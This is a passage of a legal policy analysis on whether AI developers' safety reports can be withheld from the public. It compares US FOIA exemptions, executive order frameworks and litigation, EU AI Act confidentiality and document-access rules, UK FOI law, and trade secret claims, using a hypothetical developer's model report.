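Halden's right to sue comes from *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler had given the government reports on its hiring of women and minorities, as federal contractors must, and sued to stop officials from releasing them to people who had requested them. The Supreme Court held that a company cannot use FOIA itself to block disclosure, because the exemptions permit an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. However, a separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority, and a court can set aside an agency decision that would violate it. Lawyers call such a case a reverse-FOIA suit.

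Halden would be in a weaker position in court than the reporter. In a suit to block release (a "reverse-FOIA" suit), the judge reviews the agency's reasoning on the existing record and mostly defers to it, whereas the judge in the reporter's suit would decide the question afresh. However, the D.C. Circuit treats the Trade Secrets Act as at least as broad as Exemption 4, so officials who agree that a passage falls under the exemption can rarely choose to release it. They can also argue that the Act forbids release, and if that argument succeeded, the foreseeable harm test would not apply.

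Exemption 4 gives much less protection to what CAISI finds out by itself. After the 2008 financial crisis, the news company Bloomberg asked the Federal Reserve which banks had taken emergency loans from it. The federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2010 that the Fed had not "obtained" information about its own lending from the banks. By the same logic, CAISI does not obtain its own test results from Halden, except where they would reveal something Halden had told it in confidence. If the testing agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that federal law provides for joint research, the agency may still protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years.

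### Other laws, classified material and internal debate

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects from disclosure. That statute must either leave officials no discretion or specify what to withhold, and if Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite this part of FOIA. The Justice Department keeps a list of the statutes that courts have accepted. The foreseeable harm test does not apply to Exemption 3, so it is the safest basis an agency has for withholding records.

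The choice of agency also matters. A 1959 law protects almost any information about the National Security Agency's activities, so a report that Halden sent there would be nearly impossible to obtain under the Act. A 2002 law lets companies send the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure, and if they mark it as such, the department must not release it in response to a request.

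The statute that matters most for AI is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains that Congress passed it so that companies could voluntarily share threat information with the government and with each other. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which are information needed to describe or identify a threat, including a security flaw or a way to exploit one. It also covers "defensive measures", which detect, prevent or reduce a threat. When a company shares either with the government under the Act, officials must keep it from the public "without discretion". The Corvane flaw is a cyber threat indicator, but Halden's training method fits neither definition.

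An older request about a company's security shows how an agency can cite several exemptions at once. VR Systems, an elections vendor in Tallahassee, wrote to a senator in 2019 that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had led a "proactive hunt" there. When someone requested the records, the department found 19 pages and withheld them all under Exemptions 3, 4 and 7(E), according to its letter on the appeal (DHS, 2025). Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement techniques.

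Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The D.C. Circuit (2025) restated that the information must meet the order's criteria and that officials must have followed the order in classifying it. Judges seldom second-guess officials' predictions of harm to national security, but they check whether officials followed the required procedure.

Exemption 5 protects internal debate, legal advice and some communications with the president. It applies only to documents that stay within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to letters from outsiders who were pursuing their own interests with the government. It therefore doesn't cover Halden's report, though it probably covers a CAISI analyst's memo recommending what to do about the report.

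Putting these together, an official might sort the eight items like this. The testers' names fall under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy.

| Item in the Halden report | Likeliest ground for withholding | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold crossed | Exemption 4 | Closed until Halden publishes it |
| Test score against experts | Exemption 4 | Closed until Halden publishes it |
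| Training compute and method | Exemption 4 | Closed |
| Set-up that drew the capability out | Exemption 4, or 1 if officials classify it | Closed |
| Flaw in Corvane's product | Exemption 3, if Halden shared it under the 2015 Act | Closed |
| Safeguard's failure rate | Exemption 4 | Open to argument |
| Release date | Exemption 4 | Closed until the day |
| Testers' names | Exemption 6 | Closed |

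### The gap that *Milner* left

None of the nine exemptions covers information simply because it is dangerous. Agencies could once withhold some such information under Exemption 2, which concerns "internal personnel rules and practices", because for about thirty years several courts stretched it to cover material that would help people get around the law.

Glen Milner, who lived near a naval weapons depot in Washington State, asked the Navy for maps showing how far an explosion there would reach. The Navy refused, saying the maps would help someone plan an attack. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters such as hiring, pay and discipline. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, acknowledged the danger but said the Navy could classify the maps, show that it had compiled them for law enforcement and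 that release would endanger someone, or ask Congress for a new statute. Within a year Congress passed a statute letting the Defense Department withhold sensitive details of its own infrastructure, but it has passed nothing similar for AI.

The gap does not matter much for most of a developer's report, because companies usually treat dangerous information as private, and Exemption 4 then protects it. If Exemption 4 does not cover a piece of dangerous information, the agency may have no basis for withholding it.

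Suppose CAISI tests an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and discovers a series of prompts that gets the model to give real help with growing a pathogen. Exemption 4 does not apply because CAISI produced the finding itself. The 2015 Act deals with computer security, so it doesn't cover the prompts. The exemptions for law enforcement records and internal deliberations don't apply either, because the result is a finished factual finding that nobody compiled for law enforcement. Unless some other statute fits, officials would have to classify the prompts or release them to anyone who asked.

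CAISI used to publish many of its findings on its own initiative. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that the center had been told to stop. If those reports are right, FOIA requests are one of the few ways left for the public to learn what the center finds, and the weaknesses in the exemptions matter more.

### The voluntary framework and GOLD EAGLE

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a few weeks after pulling an earlier version at the last minute, when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) divides the order into a part on cybersecurity and a part on early access to what the order calls "covered frontier models".

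The order leaves the definition of a covered frontier model to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, who must build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and use it to set the threshold. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it. "Trusted partners" may get it next, ahead of the public. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier plan had allowed the government 90 days, and that the order disclaims any licensing power.

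Around August 1, officials finished the framework that puts this into practice, but they have not published it. A White House official told reporters on August 3 that it was unclassified, but that this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers or who has seen it. The framework may ask developers for access to a model but not for a written report.

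GOLD EAGLE is the clearinghouse that the order's cybersecurity part called for. The White House, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon launched it on July 14 to collect and rank security flaws from across industries. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that the government named no participating company and no statute that authorizes it. But a senior official said at the launch that without the 2015 Act's protections "this effort is fundamentally challenged". That is plausible, since GOLD EAGLE gathers the kind of information the Act covers. The framework is not that kind of information, but the government has since used the same Act to keep it secret.

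### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy requested six kinds of record from ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2026). It asked for records including the text of the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the names of the companies taking part in each program, and the legal authority for each program. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks.

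Protect Democracy sued in the federal court in Washington on September 1 and asked the court to act quickly. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have given the agencies two weeks to search and until September 30 to produce the records, with an index justifying whatever they withheld. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from left and right had written to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

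Within two weeks of the lawsuit, the science office made its first release, 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On September 15 both sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records of legal authority. The Information reported that the two sides had reached an agreement that month.

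The refusal of all 30 records came on October 30, in a letter that ONCD sent for all four offices. Bot Mutiny went through the accompanying index group by group:

| Records withheld | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
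| 28 emails and letters to AI labs naming trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials added that they could not separate out any releasable passages. The index lists no document setting out the terms of GOLD EAGLE, so either the government gave companies no such document or the search missed it. The dates show that ONCD or Commerce was already naming trusted partners on June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished.

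As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

### How well the government's grounds hold up

The government's strongest case for withholding is the draft order. Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and legal advice, and this draft predates the signed order by nine days. Oddly, officials identified it as the only record covering the legal authority for both programs. If no finished document sets out that authority, Protect Democracy learned something from the index even though it received no pages.

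Withholding the framework is harder to defend under Exemption 5. Officials announced that it was finished, so it is difficult to describe as part of a continuing debate, and they showed it to companies, so it is difficult to call internal. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), defenders of the secrecy have cited the document's evolving nature. But agencies eventually revise most of their policies, and the likelihood of revision doesn't make a policy already in use a draft.

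The remaining privilege covers presidential communications, which courts have let agencies withhold under Exemption 5. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who filed his own request, therefore went too far when he told The Daily Signal that these agencies have no executive privilege to claim. The closest precedent still favors release. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington warned against "secret law" and ordered the State Department to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, because the government had circulated it as settled policy and could not show that it had restricted access to it.

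The framework's timeline complicates the use of Exemption 1. According to the White House, the framework was unclassified on August 3, but the government says it was classified by October 30. Only the passages on thresholds may be classified, in which case officials should have blacked those out and released the rest of the seven pages. Or someone may have classified the document after the request arrived. The executive order on classification allows that, but only document by document and with a senior official's personal involvement or direction. A judge can ask for proof of that step without weighing national security.

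A smaller doubt comes from the October letter, in which officials wrote that release could be expected to cause "grave damage". That phrase matches none of the three levels in the classification order, which are "exceptionally grave damage", "serious damage" and "damage". It is probably loose drafting, but an affidavit to the court would have to be more exact.

Exemption 1 is more convincing for the emails to AI labs. A list of the organizations with early access to a model that can break into networks would help foreign spies choose targets. Exemption 4 is also plausible on its face, because customer lists are clearly commercial information and officials say they drew the names from lists that the labs submitted in confidence. But the government itself chose whom to clear, just as the Federal Reserve itself decided to lend to a particular bank. Protect Democracy could argue that it is requesting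 the government's choices, not the labs' lists. The court in Washington isn't bound by the Bloomberg decision and might not separate the choices from the lists.

Even if the names stay withheld, the emails must contain other information. Officials could black out the names and release the rest, which would probably show how many partners the government approved for each model and on what conditions. Courts tend to trust an agency that says it has tried to separate what it can release from what it can't, but that is harder to believe when the agency found nothing to release in 46 pages.

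That brings in Exemption 3, so it matters whether the 2015 Act was in force. The Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, for about six weeks, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies at the time to reconsider whether to keep sharing information. Congress revived the Act until January 30, 2026, and then renewed it through September 30 in a law that President Trump signed on February 3, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. The renewal was retroactive to the original expiry, which closed the gaps, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

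The next extension, in a stopgap funding bill, moved the Act's expiry to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* reported the change on September 1 (DiMolfetta, 2026). Every record in the index dates from between May 24 and September 17, so the Act was in force throughout that period, as it was when ONCD sent its letter.

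The Act was in force, but it does not seem to apply. It protects threat indicators and defensive measures that someone *shared with* the government, but officials wrote the framework. They could argue that a passage in it repeats something a company had shared, which might justify withholding that passage. A customer list isn't a threat indicator in any ordinary sense either. The government's best argument is that giving hospitals and banks early access to a powerful model, so that they can find their own flaws before attackers do, is a defensive measure, and that the lists are part of it. That reading is ingenious, but it would extend a rule about technical warnings to information about who gets to use a product.

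If the judge accepts that customer lists count as cybersecurity information, a developer could plausibly put the same label on almost anything it tells the government about a model's hacking ability. The agency could then withhold that information without showing that disclosure would cause foreseeable harm, because Exemption 3 has no such test. Halden could send its whole report under the Act, and the reporter would have no argument left for releasing the 6% failure rate, since a weak safeguard is arguably a security flaw too.

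*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law through 2035. If Congress lets it expire on December 11, it will still protect whatever companies shared while it was in force. A warning about Corvane that Halden sent on December 10 would stay exempt from disclosure under Exemption 3. If Halden waited until December 14, then to withhold the warning officials would have to find another exemption or classify the flaw.

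## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat the same reports?

European officials receive much more detail from AI developers than American officials do. Unlike FOIA, EU law requires them in some cases to weigh the public's interest in seeing a document against a company's interest in keeping it confidential. The European Commission often avoids this weighing by presuming that whole files are confidential. British officials see only what companies choose to show them, but UK records law makes the weighing harder to avoid.

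### What developers send the AI Office

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and Halden's H-7 took 300 times that many. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

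The Act states these duties in general terms. Independent experts filled in the details in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

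Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories send the AI Office their safety framework within five business days of approving it. They also send a Model Report by the day a model goes on the market, and may redact only what national security laws require. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim version without delay.

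Most of Halden's eight items would be in its Model Report. Halden would have to give all its relevant test results, compare them with human scores, and explain how its testers drew out the model's abilities. It would have to describe its training method, its safeguards and their limitations, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The chapter doesn't require Halden to report flaws in other companies' software, but Halden would have to attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample from the intrusion tests could easily show how H-7 got into Corvane's product.

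Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within 15. The breach category has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it might well have covered the attack on Hugging Face that Cal OES found not reportable, although OpenAI could argue that the Act doesn't apply to experimental models it had not released. Signatories must also send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving an incident, which California does not require.

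Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand documents, commission its own evaluations, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets the European Commission make a developer switch off its logging during an evaluation so that the company can't watch the tests.

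The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, with high-level descriptions of the risk results and safeguards, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything whose publication would weaken a safeguard, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a wider category than the trade secrets that California lets developers remove. Unlike developers under California's law, they do not have to describe what they cut. Halden could arguably comply by publishing a summary that mentions H-7's filter but omits its 6% failure rate.

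### The confidentiality duty in Article 78

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including the full versions of reports. This is meant to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, investigations, court proceedings, public and national security, and classified information.

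Article 78 is the nearest EU equivalent of California's exemption, but it protects interests, whereas California's exemption protects types of document. The 6% failure rate doesn't become confidential just because Halden put it in a Model Report. Officials must also apply the confidentiality duty "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the law on public access to documents. Article 78 therefore gives the Commission reasons to refuse a request but doesn't decide the outcome.

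The article also allows officials to request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion protects the company from leaks, but if a historian asks for H-7's report in 2040, the Commission may no longer have it.

The duty doesn't affect any rights authorities have to issue warnings, so it wouldn't stop them from alerting hospitals to the Corvane flaw. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

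### Asking the Commission for a Model Report

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to FOIA, lets any EU citizen or resident request documents that the EU institutions hold. Officials have 15 working days to answer and can take another 15. If they refuse, the requester can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then either sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration but can't order a release.

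Suppose a reporter in Vienna requests Halden's Model Report. EUmonitor's *Regulation 2001/1049* summarizes the grounds on which the Commission could refuse. One is public security. If officials expect release to harm it, they must refuse, however useful the document would be to the public. In *Sison v Council* (2007), the EU's Court of Justice gave them wide discretion to judge that harm. The Commission would probably withhold the Corvane flaw and the set-up that drew out H-7's hacking ability on this ground. The exception could also cover prompts that help someone grow a pathogen, so the EU lacks the gap *Milner* left in American law.

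Officials can also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". They must show that the harm is reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical, which is more than the US Supreme Court now requires under Exemption 4. The reporter could argue that no competitor would gain from knowing the 6% rate and that, even if one would, Halden's customers and the likely targets of an attack need to know it.

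Arguments that the public interest requires disclosure rarely succeed. Wyatt's *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* critically examines how the courts have interpreted that interest. In one case, Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked an EU agency for documents on iBorderCtrl, a publicly funded AI project to build an automated lie detector for border checks. In 2021 the General Court told the agency to look again at some of the documents, but it found no overriding public interest in releasing the commercially sensitive ones. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023.

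### Files that the Commission presumes to be confidential

The reporter might not get to argue about the 6%, because EU courts let the Commission refuse access to some categories of file without examining each document. The Court of Justice accepted a presumption against disclosure for state aid cases in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010) and for merger cases in *Agrofert* (2012). It reasoned that the rules for those procedures already restrict who may see the file, and that public requests would make the restrictions pointless. A requester can try to rebut the presumption, but must do so without seeing the document. While the presumption holds, the Commission doesn't have to release even the harmless parts.

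In December 2024 the Commission wrote a list of these categories into its own rules. The list includes procedures under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies. In *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, Privacy International objects that no court had recognized a presumption under either law. Privacy International is a campaign group that the Commission has refused access to documents, but it quotes internal guidance that tells officials to refuse some other files for which the courts have "not (yet)" accepted a presumption.

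The closest precedent for a Model Report is a risk assessment that the social media company X sent the Commission in September 2023. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), a journalist requested the report two weeks after it arrived. The Commission refused, opened an investigation into X that December, and then cited the investigation as a further reason for refusing. X later published a redacted version, as the law required, and the journalist continued to seek the missing passages.

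The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to review the report passage by passage. The Commission declined, arguing that wanting to check whether a platform obeys the law is a private interest. Anjinho rejected that argument and confirmed a finding of maladministration in May 2026, more than two and a half years after the original access request, but the Commission did not have to release anything. In January she had opened another inquiry after the Commission used the same presumption to withhold papers on TikTok and Romania's 2024 presidential election. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* describes that inquiry.

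Her argument only partly applies to AI. She reasoned that platforms can't expect to keep their whole risk assessments secret, because they must publish them. Halden would have to publish only a summary, and only under a voluntary code. The Commission could also point to its July 2026 regulation on AI Act proceedings. Under that regulation, even an accused developer may see only redacted documents, while a few outside lawyers and experts read the full file under strict terms. Those restrictions resemble the ones that persuaded the courts in merger cases.

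A Model Report, however, is a routine filing that a company makes when it launches a product, much like the clinical study reports that drug companies file with the EU's medicines regulator. In *PTC Therapeutics* (2020), the Court of Justice held that the regulator did not have to presume those reports confidential and could release one after examining it. A presumption of confidentiality would therefore be hard to defend for a Model Report that the AI Office has received but not used in a case. It would be easier to defend once the Commission had opened a case against the developer. The Commission can open one even after someone has requested the report, as it did with X.

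A lawsuit by the developer could also keep some documents from the public. In February 2026 the EU General Court rejected a request from a lawyer for ByteDance, then TikTok's owner, for documents on the company's designation under the Digital Markets Act. Comte (2026) reported that the judges relied on the exception for court proceedings because ByteDance had challenged the designation.

No request for a Model Report has a known outcome, but researchers have asked for less sensitive papers. Gorwa, in *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, requested the responses to a 2024 consultation that fed into the Code, then narrowed his request to the 22 from AI model providers. He pointed out that all respondents had agreed to let the Commission publish their answers. The Commission missed both its deadlines before sending him two batches of files, and the request's public page doesn't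 record whether they included the 22 responses. Since these respondents had already agreed to publication, a contested Model Report would probably take much longer.

### What the United Kingdom receives and may withhold

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, and developers give it access and information voluntarily. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter noted, in a statement published with it, that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". Halden could send the institute all eight items or none, and could insist on a promise of confidentiality before sending anything.

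The institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it, and anyone in the world can make a request. The Act's exemptions are either absolute or qualified. Officials can refuse a request under an absolute exemption without considering the public interest. Under a qualified exemption, they must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

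| UK exemption | Must officials weigh the public interest? | What it might cover in the Halden report |
|---|---|---|
| National security (section 24) | Yes | The set-up that drew the capability out |
| Information from or about the security services (section 23) | No | Anything that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, contributed |
| Health and safety (section 38) | Yes | The Corvane flaw, since hospitals use the software |
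| Information given in confidence (section 41) | Not under the Act, but judges consider it | Nearly all of it |
| Trade secrets and commercial interests (section 43) | Yes | The training method, and perhaps the failure rate |
| Personal data (section 40) | Usually not | The testers' names |

Officials would probably rely most on section 41. It applies if the department obtained the information from someone else, who could successfully sue over its release. Disclosure in the public interest is a defence to such a lawsuit, so officials still have to consider the public interest. But the case for disclosure has to be strong enough to justify breaking a confidence, whereas under section 43 the case for secrecy has to be the stronger one. A 6% failure rate might not justify breaking a confidence, but evidence that Halden had lied to hospitals about a known danger probably would.

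Section 41 doesn't cover what the institute discovers itself. In 2006 a tribunal held that Derry City Council had not "obtained" the terms of its contract from the other party, the airline Ryanair. By similar reasoning, if the institute's staff measured the failure rate themselves, the institute would need a qualified exemption to withhold it. One such exemption covers research the institute still plans to publish, if early release would damage the work.

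Because the arrangement is voluntary, officials have a better argument for secrecy than the Commission had in the X case. Anjinho doubted that releasing X's report would damage trust, because platforms must cooperate by law and face fines if they don't. But a developer that dislikes what the institute releases can stop sending information, and officials may count that risk as a public interest in withholding. In *Department for Business and Trade v Information Commissioner* (2025), a majority of the UK Supreme Court also held that officials can weigh the public interests behind several qualified exemptions together. Security and commercial reasons that would each fail alone could therefore together justify withholding a passage.

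A requester who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can read the document and, unlike the European Ombudsman, order its release. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

### May the public interest outweigh secrecy?

| | For dangerous details | For commercial information |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | No, if release would harm public security | Yes, if the interest is "overriding", though the Commission may presume the whole file confidential |
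| United Kingdom | Yes, except for information from or about the security services | Yes, though information given in confidence starts with the law on the company's side |
| California, for the reports that SB 53 exempts | No weighing required | No weighing required |
| California, for other records | Yes, unless a specific exemption applies | Yes, unless a specific exemption applies |
| US federal law | Not under FOIA, but officials may declassify in exceptional cases | No |

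The head of Cal OES could perhaps decide to publish an exempt report, but nobody who requests it can make her consider doing so.

Federal officials don't weigh the public interest when they apply Exemption 4. They do weigh it under Exemption 6, which covers personal privacy, and under the executive order on classification, which lets senior officials declassify information in exceptional cases when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection. If officials had classified H-7's hacking set-up, the public interest could therefore count in favor of releasing it, but not in favor of releasing the 6% failure rate.

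A reporter seeking that figure would probably have the best chance in London, provided Halden had sent it there or the institute had measured it. If British newspapers published the figure, Halden would also struggle to argue to officials in Washington or Brussels that it was still confidential. Halden's lawyers would know this when deciding what to volunteer to the institute.

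## When does a trade secret justify a redaction, and who checks?

When a developer publishes a safety document in California, it decides which passages are trade secrets, and no official has to approve the redactions. New York's law will work the same way from January 2027. Neither law defines "trade secret", so a developer's lawyers have to use a definition from elsewhere, and they have good reason to interpret it broadly.

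### Halden's report under the definition

California's general trade secrets statute protects information that has actual or potential economic value because it is not generally known to the public or to other people who could profit from it. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Federal law is similar, but it considers only whether people who could profit from the information generally know it, and it excludes anything they could easily find out by lawful means. New York has no such statute. Its courts use an older test, which defines a trade secret as information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it.

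Almost anything inside an AI company might qualify as a trade secret. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, the legal scholar Julius Hattingh (2025) lists system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work, and adds that even the fact that a company has achieved a capability could count. Suppose Halden had to publish its whole report on H-7 and wanted to black out as much as it could on trade secret grounds alone.

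| Item in the Halden report | Strength of the claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold crossed | Arguable before release, weak afterwards | It tells rivals that a line of research works, but customers will soon see that for themselves |
| Test score against experts | Weak | Rivals learn how good H-7 is, not how to match it |
| Training compute | Arguable | A rival could plan its spending around the figure, though outsiders can often estimate it |
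| Training method | Strong | A rival could copy it |
| Set-up that drew the capability out | Strong | A rival could use it to get more out of its own models |
| Flaw in Corvane's product | Very weak | It gives Halden no edge over other AI developers |
| Safeguard's failure rate | Weak | Rivals learn nothing they could build |
| Release date | Arguable in California, weak in New York | New York's test leaves out one-off events such as a launch date |
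| Testers' names | Weak | At most, a rival could try to hire them |

The trade secret claim for the training method is the easiest to defend. Halden paid to find out how an older model can write and grade useful practice exercises, and a rival that read the details could skip the research. But the method also matters for safety, since an older model that grades badly could pass its mistakes on to H-7. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that courts accept detailed instructions as trade secrets more readily than general descriptions, because a competitor can replicate them. Halden could serve both interests by publishing the fact that an older model wrote the exercises and blacking out the prompts and grading rules.

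The set-up is a harder case because Halden's trade secret claim is valid, but the redaction still deprives the public of useful information. The set-up raised H-7's score from 18 exercises to 41, and readers who can't see it can't judge whether the testers pushed H-7 to its limit or whether a slightly different set-up would have let it solve 48. Hattingh describes a similar case, in which a rival could reverse-engineer a new testing procedure from its basic premise, so the developer might lawfully black out the whole procedure. He considers this a more fundamental problem than dishonest claims, because better policing would not fix it.

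Halden's lawyers could make a respectable argument for hiding the 6% failure rate. California's definition of a trade secret counts the value of keeping information from the public, which includes customers, and H-7 would sell better if customers didn't know the rate. Rivals would also want to quote the figure when selling to hospitals.

This argument would turn every product defect into a trade secret, including a carmaker's list of brake failures. The Supreme Court distinguished lost sales from a lost edge over competitors in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. If released data show that a product has harmful side effects and buyers turn away, the Court said, the company's loss is not the taking of a trade secret. The footnote concerned the federal Constitution and doesn't bind a California judge interpreting a state statute, but it would be awkward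 for a company making this argument.

The rate helps a rival choose between filter designs only if the report also describes the filter. In that case, Halden can black out the design and leave the rate.

### When forced disclosure takes property

If California ordered Halden to publish the training method anyway, Halden could claim that the state had taken its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and *Monsanto* established that this protection can cover trade secrets.

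Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its test data to register its pesticides for sale. Congress changed the secrecy rules in 1972 and 1978, so the Supreme Court decided Monsanto's claim according to when it had submitted the data. Before the 1972 change, nobody had promised to keep the data secret, so Monsanto had no claim. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so releasing those data could be a taking. After that, Monsanto knew that the agency could publish health and safety data and submitted them anyway in exchange for permission to sell. Lawyers summarize the test as whether the owner had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy.

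The Court left the pesticide law in place, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of it. Monsanto could not get an order to stop the disclosure because it could ask the federal government for compensation. A government may have to pay for a taking of this sort and still be able to keep the policy.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in the companies' favor. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and let the state publish the lists if doing so could reduce risks to public health. The federal appeals court in Boston blocked publication, although Massachusetts had never promised the companies anything. As Hattingh explains, the judges based the expectation of secrecy on the long American practice of letting tobacco companies keep their recipes secret. The lead opinion also rejected the idea that permission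 to sell cigarettes in Massachusetts was a fair exchange for the recipes.

Halden's training method is much more like a recipe than its failure rate is. The precedents therefore protect the method quite well but the failure rate hardly at all, whatever reason Halden's lawyers give for the redaction.

The filing date matters for California's closed reports too. If the Legislature repealed the public records exemption for internal-use risk summaries in 2028 and published the summaries from 2026 and 2027, Halden would be in roughly Monsanto's position between 1972 and 1978. The state could answer that SB 53 never promised permanent secrecy. It could far more easily defend publishing summaries that Halden filed after the repeal, which is why Hattingh urges states to settle the terms while the industry is young.

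### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Developers are already testing the property argument in court over a different law, California's AB 2013. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, including the data's sources, its size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers models released since 2022. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets.

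Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on December 29, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim in the complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and is too vague to follow. The day after suing, xAI published a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, and argued that full compliance would reveal them.

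xAI makes two versions of the property claim. The bolder one treats the law as an outright seizure of property, and Hattingh knows of no company that has won a trade secret case on that theory. In the more usual version, a court weighs the economic harm, the purpose of the law and what the company could reasonably have expected. xAI's best point there is that the law applies retroactively. California can say that anyone who sells AI in the state accepts its conditions, but a company that released a model in 2023 can no longer choose to withhold it.

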